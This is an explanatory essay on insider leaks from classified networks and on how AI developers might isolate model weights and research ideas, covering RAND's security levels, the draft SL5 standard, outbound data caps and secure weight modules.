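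The task force had moderate confidence that WikiLeaks did not have the Gold folder, a better-protected directory on DevLAN that held the final versions of all the tools. WikiLeaks had published older material even though the versions in the Gold folder were newer and easier to use. Extra protection may not be the only reason the folder probably wasn't taken, because it was also several terabytes, which made it harder to copy.

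The Justice Department said the leak caused "exceptionally grave harm" to national security, the legal standard for Top Secret information. Axios' *Ex-CIA hacker who leaked secrets to WikiLeaks gets 40 years in prison* (2024) instead called the leaks largely inconsequential because most of the documents were manuals for old tools. But even an old manual can help a foreign government recognise a CIA program on its own computers and work out what the agency has already taken.

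Schulte denied being the source. His first trial ended in March 2020 with a mistrial on several Espionage Act charges, though the jury convicted him of contempt and lying to the FBI, according to The Dissenter's *Jury Finds Former CIA Programmer Guilty Of Leaking CIA Hacking Materials*. He represented himself at a second trial, where the jury convicted him in July 2022 of four counts of espionage, four of computer hacking and one of lying to the FBI, according to Reuters' *Ex-CIA employee's conviction in big secrets leak is largely upheld* (2023). The judge later threw out a further conviction for obstruction.

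In February 2024 he received 40 years in prison, mostly for the leak but also for possessing child sexual abuse material. It was the longest sentence so far for disclosing defence secrets outside traditional spying, according to RCFP's *A record sentence in the ‘Vault 7’ leak case*. An appeal was under way in July 2025, when Inner City Press reported a related ruling.

### Why controls were weak inside the boundary

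Both networks existed for research. Scientists at Los Alamos needed supercomputers, large shared files and a quick way to move unclassified work. Developers at the CIA needed to reuse each other's code, as researchers at AI companies do. Every extra password or approval slowed these users down, and they had a lot of influence over how the networks ran.

According to the CIA report, units had kept their own systems outside the control of the agency's main computing staff, citing the need for "mission functionality and speed". The centre's culture had put creativity and collaboration ahead of security. The CIA had also been slow to extend monitoring to systems not connected to its main network, which the report attributes to resource choices and "cultural resistance".

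Isolation probably made these choices easier to defend. If everyone on a network has passed a background check and no outsider can connect to it, shared passwords can seem like a small risk, and a limited security budget will tend to go to systems exposed to the internet. This is partly an inference, because neither agency's investigators explicitly wrote that isolation caused the weak controls. Deadlines and neglect would explain some of the problems even without isolation.

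Los Alamos had labels, logs and an alarm, but nobody with the right information reviewed them together, while the CIA's DevLAN had almost nothing to review. Investigators could therefore reconstruct Lee's transfers file by file years later, but could not estimate the CIA's loss to within a factor of 100.

### Manning, Snowden and Teixeira

Insiders have also taken large amounts of material from the main classified networks. Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, copied more than 700,000 documents from SIPRNet onto rewritable discs and gave them to WikiLeaks in 2010. Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA) in Hawaii, used automated software to collect files from the agency's internal Top Secret network and carried them out in 2013, reportedly on thumb drives. US officials have estimated that he took about 1.5 million documents, but how many he took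 or gave to journalists is disputed. Jack Teixeira, a computer technician in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, used JWICS to read intelligence reports in 2022 and 2023. He typed out some, photographed printed copies of others, and shared hundreds of documents on the chat service Discord.

After Manning's leak, the Defense Department stopped most SIPRNet computers from writing to removable media, and a 2011 presidential order led agencies to set up programmes for detecting insider threats. After Snowden's, the NSA began requiring a second administrator for certain sensitive actions (a "two-person rule") and planned to cut the number of administrators sharply. After Teixeira's, the Defense Department reviewed who had access to intelligence and tightened controls on Top Secret documents and phones in secure rooms.

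Teixeira's case suggests that the earlier changes helped limit the number of documents an insider could leak. He took paper out of the building, and he leaked roughly a thousandth as many documents as Manning, though he may not have wanted more, since he was mainly trying to impress friends online. But the changes did not stop him, a technician, from reading intelligence about the war in Ukraine that he did not need for his job. Supervisors caught him taking notes on intelligence and told him to stop, but they did not remove his access. At Los Alamos, too, people noticed something odd and did not follow it up.

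### What insider controls can do

Compartments limit the damage even if nobody notices the thief. Suppose a laboratory has 50 projects of equal size and each researcher works on three. One dishonest researcher could copy all 50 on a fully open network, but only three, or 6 percent, if each project had its own compartment. Honest researchers would then have to ask for permission whenever somebody else's project might already contain a solution to their problem. The CIA task force recommended compartments for the agency's most dangerous tools, covering people and their knowledge as well as files.

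Media locks and two-person rules make bulk copying harder, but they do little to stop someone from writing information down or memorizing it. In May 2025 US prosecutors charged Nathan Laatsch, a computer specialist at the Defense Intelligence Agency, with trying to give classified information to a foreign government. Prosecutors said he had copied it by hand onto notepaper at his desk and carried the pages out. He worked with the agency's insider threat division, so he presumably knew what its monitoring could detect.

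Monitoring works best when combined with other information. The 180 weekly alerts at Los Alamos were too many to investigate fully, but in 1994 an official could have taken a few minutes to compare the names with a short list of people under investigation. However, investigators want to keep such a list secret, especially from the suspect's colleagues. One solution would be a small team with access to both the alerts and the list, though that team would hold a lot of private information about staff.

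India's air force appears to have managed a long investigation of this kind. Its intelligence staff watched a serving officer for months before his arrest, according to *IAF had Wing Commander under surveillance for months before arrest* (Rana, 2026). He is accused of passing sensitive defence information to Pakistani operatives who allegedly drew him in through a honey trap, the use of romance or sex to recruit a source. In November 2026 the air force chief, Ashutosh Dixit, warned of growing insider threats at a time when people are easier targets than hardware, according to the Free Press Journal's *‘Espionage, Not Honey Trap’* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Insider threats, network air gaps, secret rooms* (2026) connected his warning to India's air-gapped defence networks.

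Strict controls can also damage the work they protect. In April 1999 the US energy secretary suspended scientific work on the nuclear laboratories' classified computers while staff improved security. By January 2000 the Energy Department's security chief said it was almost impossible to move nuclear secrets to unclassified computers. The Congressional Research Service noted concerns that the tense atmosphere was hurting the laboratories' scientific mission.

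### One insider compared with remote hackers

In 2016, remote hackers stole 235 gigabytes from the South Korean military's internal network, in one of the few such thefts whose size has been published. The low estimate for the CIA theft is somewhat smaller, and the high estimate is about 145 times larger. Schulte worked alone and, unlike those hackers, already had an account.

Gigabytes are a poor measure of value. Lee's files totaled 806 megabytes, less than 1/290 of the South Korean loss, but they included programs and data that had taken decades to develop. Comparisons in pages are even less reliable. Officials described Lee's files as more than 400,000 pages, using about two kilobytes a page, while the CIA report used about 15. At the CIA report's rate, Lee's files would come to about 52,000 pages.

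The number of known cases is also a biased guide to whether insiders or remote hackers are the worse threat. Manning, Snowden and Schulte became famous because newspapers and WikiLeaks published what they took. A government that steals files remotely has good reason to hide it, and nobody has said publicly how much Chinese hackers took from Japan's classified networks. Insiders who work for foreign governments also hide what they do. Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent, sold secrets to Moscow on and off for more than 20 years before his arrest in 2001. The public record leaves out an unknown amount of both remote theft and spying by insiders.

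## What AI developers can and cannot isolate

A company that builds advanced AI has a research network much like the CIA's DevLAN, where people want to reuse each other's code. Unlike the CIA, it also lets millions of outsiders use its most valuable file, the model weights, over the internet. How much isolation can help depends on what the company wants to protect and who has to work with it every day.

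### What a state would want

Stealing a model's weights spares the thief the cost of training. RAND (2024), an American research institute, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It estimated that running a stolen model would cost less than half a cent in computing per 750 words or so. The thief can also remove the model's safeguards. According to *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), this takes relatively few extra training examples and leaves the model's abilities intact.

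A state might want the company's training methods even more than its models, which are useful only until better ones appear. The thief can use a stolen method to improve every model it trains afterwards. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that between 2012 and 2023 better methods halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. However, only a thief with plenty of chips and skilled engineers can use such a method.

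The company's code contains working versions of many of these methods. Its research results show which ideas succeeded and which failed, and a rival who knows this can avoid spending months repeating the failures.

Many employees work with model weights, code and research methods every day. Google DeepMind acknowledged in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) that training a large model takes so many teams that many people end up with access to the weights. Few of them need a copy, though. RAND pointed out that most work with weights can go through an interface that makes copying difficult. Code and methods are harder to restrict, because engineers have to read the programs they fix and researchers have to understand the methods they improve.

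### Training, research and serving customers

During training, thousands of chips continually update the weights. Engineers have to watch for faults and restart failed machines, but nobody outside the company needs a connection, and staff can bring in the training data beforehand.

Research is more varied. Researchers fine-tune models (train them a little further on selected examples), test them and study how they work inside, and they often want to download software while they work. To serve customers, the company loads finished weights onto computers that receive questions from the internet and send back answers.

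A company could put an air gap around training and, with more disruption, around research. It can't put one around the copies of the model that serve customers over the internet, because every question has to reach a computer that holds the weights. With an air gap, someone would have to carry the questions in and the answers out by hand.

Serving customers also requires more copies of a model's weights. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that the weights of the AI company's Claude models are in many data centres belonging to Amazon, Google and Microsoft. This is partly an inference from the number of regions in which Amazon offers Claude. If the claim is right, a theft could begin with a mistake or a dishonest employee at a supplier, much as the theft of the State Department's email began with a weakness at Microsoft.

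### Five security levels for model weights

RAND's 2024 report proposed five security levels, each defined by the attackers it should usually stop.

| Level | Attackers | Example of a requirement |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | A log of who opens the weights |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights on servers only, never on laptops |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying difficult |
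| SL4 | Leading state hackers in most of their ordinary operations | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | The most capable states in most of their top-priority operations | A completely isolated network, except for weights that serve customers |

The exception in the last row is large because it covers the copies from which most companies make their money. RAND wrote that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that serving customers at that level would need further research. SecurityWeek quoted RAND's judgement that protecting internet-connected models from the most capable attackers was "currently not feasible", and reported that the necessary measures could take five years to put in place.

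RAND's higher security levels are educated guesses. The 32 experts it interviewed largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but not about what would stop a state. Some thought the SL3 measures would keep out every attacker, while others thought no system would seriously hinder a state's top-priority operation. Some also wanted to limit access to the weights to a few tens of people, which others considered unnecessary or unworkable.

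### The draft standard for Security Level 5

In March 2026 the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group, published a first draft of a standard for the top security level. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker with about 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. It covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as those involving buildings and chips.

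Under the draft, a company would develop, train and internally use its most sensitive models on a network with no outside connections. Inside it, weight enclaves would hold the weights and the computers that need direct access to them. The public could not reach the network, so model copies that serve customers would need other protection.

Suppose a researcher wants to test a new way of fine-tuning the model. She goes to a room where phones and other wireless devices are forbidden, and writes her program on the wider isolated network, where she can try it on a less sensitive model. She can't type commands directly into the enclave. Colleagues test the program, and the company adds a cryptographic signature, because the enclave's chips run only signed programs. The program then runs on the real weights, and a summary of the results comes back through a link that hardware limits to a fixed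 speed. If testing and signing take two hours, she gets perhaps four attempts in a working day, when she might have made thirty on an ordinary network.

In return, the draft would make it hard for one dishonest researcher to steal the weights. Two people would have to approve sensitive operations on them, and one of the two would need the highest level of vetting. At Los Alamos, by contrast, Wen Ho Lee could move a weapons code to the open network by typing a label.

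Thiergart and colleagues call the network air-gapped, but it could include several sites joined by encrypted links. Traffic on each link would pass through two encryption devices in turn, made by different manufacturers, so a flaw in one would not expose it. If those links ran over shared lines, the network would resemble SIPRNet and not meet CISA's strict definition of an air gap. The enclaves are an example of strict segmentation because an automated link joins them to the wider network.

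Each enclave must fit in a single building, and the company may not connect two enclaves directly by network. Anything too large for the capped link has to travel on encrypted drives or similar media. This could be a serious problem for training, because chips have to keep exchanging updates as the model learns, and a full update can be as large as the model. If two buildings needed to exchange updates once a minute, they would need 1,440 exchanges a day, but a courier making one daily trip would allow only one.

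Thiergart and colleagues concede that training across several sites might be infeasible under their rule. They speculate about a kind of training that would need only daily exchanges between sites, and ask whether several encryption devices in series could make a long-distance link safe enough to relax that rule. A company that can fit its training into one building avoids the problem, but the largest training runs may need more power than one building can get.

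Drives have also been the usual way for malware to cross air gaps. Encryption would protect the weights if a courier lost a drive, and the signature rule should stop most malware on an incoming drive from running, but someone would still have to handle every drive correctly.

The draft also leaves open whether companies can vet their own staff well enough. Employees would fill in a "Private SF-86", modelled on the form whose answers hackers copied from OPM, and the company would repeat its checks every 13 to 18 months. But a company cannot lawfully see much of what a government investigator can. Thiergart and colleagues think companies may need government help, and have not decided how to screen foreign citizens or how much monitoring is feasible under the laws of states such as California. The completed forms would also be worth stealing, since they would show a foreign intelligence service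 who had access to the weights and which of those people were in debt.

The task force wants companies to have the option of reaching SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to activate it within six months of deciding to. It thanks security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI for their contributions, but those contributions do not commit either company to adopting the standard.

### How a cap on outbound data works

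A cap on outbound data can protect weights because they are so large. Rinberg, who wrote a paper on such limits with four co-authors, makes the same point: weights are very large and text outputs are small. The minimum time a thief needs to send a file through a link is:

time = size ÷ bandwidth

A link that carries 10 billion bits a second can send a terabyte of model weights (8 trillion bits) in 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes. A slower link delays weights far more than it delays a small file.

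| What the thief wants | 10 gigabits a second | 1 megabit a second | 100 kilobits a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 terabyte of weights | 13 minutes | 93 days | 2.5 years |
| 1 gigabyte of code | Under 1 second | 2.2 hours | 22 hours |
| A 100-kilobyte research note | Under a thousandth of a second | 0.8 seconds | 8 seconds |

A model that takes 2.5 years to steal will be badly out of date when the last piece arrives. If better methods kept halving the computing needed to train an equally good model every eight months, the thief could by then train one with about a fourteenth of the original computing. The company would also have 2.5 years to notice the theft.

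A thief can shorten these times by compressing the weights. Developers often store each weight as a 16-bit number. Rounding the weights to 4 bits would cut 2.5 years to about eight months and may make the model only somewhat worse. The thief could also hide pieces of the weights inside ordinary-looking answers, which is one reason Thiergart and colleagues want companies to monitor the link as well as cap it.

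A low cap may be tolerable for internal research. If a 500-word answer takes about 3 kilobytes, 100 kilobits a second allows about four answers a second, or 360,000 a day. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing the model's working notes before an answer leaves the enclave, so that more answers fit under the cap. They have not yet set a figure for the cap, and they acknowledge that the method fails if the outputs people need are nearly as large as the weights.

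Serving customers takes much more bandwidth. A service that sends out a billion such answers a day needs an average of about 280 megabits a second, enough to carry a terabyte in eight hours. A thief who used the whole link would cut off the customers and be noticed, but one who used 1 percent of it could still copy a terabyte in about a month. Splitting the service among 20 data centres would allow a lower cap at each, but a thief who got into several could take a different part of the weights from each. At a public service, a cap mainly gives the company time to notice a theft.

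RAND's experts argued heatedly about caps. Some thought them extremely useful and easy to tolerate, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. The two sides may have had different uses in mind, since a cap that barely affects an isolated research enclave could make a popular public service unusable.

### Ideas are too small to cap

Even the slowest link in the table can carry a research note in eight seconds, and a company could not lower the cap on speed enough to stop the note without also stopping the work. Some ideas can leak without a computer network. Experts told Brass-Gershovich and colleagues that an overheard phone call could have given away the central idea of the transformer, the design behind most language models.

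Ideas are also spread across chat, email and code repositories, much as diplomats' aims are spread across unclassified email. In a hypothetical case, an engineer reserves twice the usual number of chips for a test of "the new ordering". Three weeks later, a colleague asks in a group chat why the test finished early. A slide for managers includes a forecast of a 40 percent saving on the next training run, and a change in the code repository alters the order in which a program reads its training examples. None of the four items explains the discovery by itself, but a thief who has them all knows roughly what the company changed, that it worked, and how much money the company expects to save.

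He might be wrong, since the saving could come from something else the company changed that month. But he can test his guess on a small model, which is easier than checking a guess about another government's negotiating position.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider compartments the main defence for ideas, and describe five levels of protection to match those for weights. The lower levels are fairly cheap. The second, for instance, limits sensitive research to the teams that need it. The fourth involves air-gapped networks for work on the protected ideas, a ban on AI coding assistants that run elsewhere, and strict rules on foreign travel. The fifth adds on-site living quarters and bars anyone from working in more than one of the most sensitive compartments. This last rule makes work particularly difficult for AI researchers, who often have to combine ideas from different areas.

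A company could apply the strictest rules to a few ideas, as the federal courts did with highly sensitive documents, but it would have to guess early which ideas will matter. It would also waste effort on some of them, because rivals may discover an idea independently within weeks or work it out from how the company's product behaves.

### What developers do now

AI developers' published security measures mostly aim to stop attackers less capable than a determined state. In May 2025 Anthropic announced preliminary limits on how fast data can leave the environments that hold its model weights. It also required two people to authorise access to the weights, and allowed only approved programs to run on certain computers. In a longer report, Anthropic described these measures as protection against non-state attackers. It has not published the maximum rate at which data can leave, so outsiders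 can't work out how long a theft would take.

Google DeepMind's 2025 paper, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, describes several layers of defence. The company aims to give access to model weights only to people who need it, and only for as long as they do, and a dedicated team monitors how they use it. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the company has since adopted a standard called "Security Level 2+" for models that people might misuse. The standard adds measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups to RAND's second security level.

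OpenAI appears to use more isolation, though the evidence is second-hand. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that the company kept some of its proprietary technology on offline computers, blocked internet connections unless staff had explicit approval, and restricted which employees could discuss certain projects. If the report is accurate, OpenAI was trying to protect ideas as well as weights, but the newspaper did not report how much of the company's research took place offline.

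*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of twelve developers, including Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, and identifies weight security as a common element. These policies show what companies intend to do, but they are weaker evidence of what an intruder would encounter. The Defense Department found a similar weakness in contractors' own assessments when it relied on them.

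### Finished models on isolated networks

Governments have shown that a finished model can run without the internet. In May 2024 Microsoft said it had installed a model based on GPT-4 on an isolated cloud for US intelligence agencies. The model could read files there but did not learn from them. In January 2025 OpenAI announced it would put one of its models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, for scientists from the nuclear weapons laboratories. Viggh and Tsagaratos (2026) argue in *Securing Intelligence* that air-gapped language models are a strategic necessity because cloud services raise security and privacy concerns.

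Running a finished model is the easiest of the three uses to isolate, because the weights can stay fixed for months, the users are already in approved rooms, and staff can carry in a new version when one is ready. These installations mainly protect the government's questions and documents from outsiders. For the developer, each installation adds another copy of the weights to guard, on a kind of network from which Manning, Snowden and Teixeira took secrets.

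RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes isolated SL5 buildings that would only run finished models. Data diodes would control what goes in and out, and engineers would use mathematical proofs to check the most important components. RAND thinks companies could build such centres today with proven technology, a more hopeful view than it took of SL5 two years earlier. But it recommends them only for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, because limited connectivity and fixed software would make them unsuitable for most customers.

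### A secure weight module

For services that have to stay online, Gekker and colleagues propose a secure weight module, a tamper-resistant device that would store a model's weights and do all the calculations with them inside. It would take in questions and return answers, but would have no command for copying the weights. In 2024, RAND had recommended developing a similar device, based on the hardware security modules that banks use to hold secret keys.

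Confidential computing already offers a weaker form of this protection. A protected area of a processor decrypts and uses sensitive data out of reach of the rest of the machine. Pattern Labs and Anthropic have written about using it to protect customers' data and the model. But Gekker and colleagues warn that even the most advanced versions depend on dozens of components, any one of which could expose the weights if compromised. Thiergart and colleagues add that makers of commercial AI chips do not claim to protect them against physical attack. The proposed module would have no operating system and only the functions needed to run a model, so it should have far fewer flaws for an attacker to find.

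Most of the engineering remains to be done:

- Engineers would have to fit a powerful AI chip inside the tamper-resistant case, whereas existing security modules hold fairly simple chips.
- Existing standards for tamper resistance were not written with state attackers explicitly in mind, so the module needs a stricter one.
- Researchers have to work out how much the answers themselves reveal, because someone who collects enough of them might reconstruct part of the model or train an imitation.

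As Gekker and colleagues describe it, the module would suit only finished models. The chip would write the weights to its memory once and not change them, so a company could not train a model in it. Researchers who study a model's inner workings would also need more than the model's answers. Still, a working module would protect the copies that an air gap can't, including those in other companies' data centres, though it would not protect the ideas in the company's chat and email.

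### Whether companies will accept the cost

Supporters of full isolation think it is achievable if companies start early. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* calls for a national effort to reach the top level. Much of the work cannot be rushed, because approved buildings take years to construct and chip designers have to include security features before manufacturing begins. A company that waits for a theft or a much more dangerous model before starting will probably be too late.

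Supporters also have a good answer to the objection that isolated models can't earn money. Thiergart and colleagues expect companies to get a growing share of their value from using models internally to automate AI research. A model whose most valuable work is internal needs no public connection, so isolating it would lose the company much less revenue.

Sceptics can reply that this only shifts the burden to research. The experts RAND consulted for its 2024 report disagreed most about measures that would harm productivity and collaboration. Those who met in May 2025 to advise Brass-Gershovich and colleagues had a similar dispute. Few of them denied the need for strong security or its high cost, but they disagreed about whether the protection was worth the disruption. Gekker and colleagues, who favour better vetting, accept that overly strict rules can slow research and make a company less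 attractive to talented people.

Competition strengthens the sceptics' case. A company that isolates its researchers when its rivals do not falls behind immediately, while the theft it hopes to prevent may never happen. If a hostile state stole a dangerous model, some of the harm would also fall on people outside the company, so a company that considers only its own losses will spend too little on preventing theft. A government could change that by requiring every developer to isolate its researchers or by paying for part of the isolation.

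The evidence supports optimism about isolating model weights much more than about isolating research ideas. A company could plausibly put its few most sensitive models in enclaves, limit how much data can leave them and keep most of its research elsewhere, much as South Korea's new rules keep strict isolation for the highest grade of data. Companies seem unlikely to move their whole research staff into windowless rooms without phones unless a government orders it or a serious theft changes people's minds.

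Companies that are unsure could still build one enclave and test it with a real research team. They would learn how many experiments the team lost to code reviews and the outbound cap, which experts have so far only estimated.
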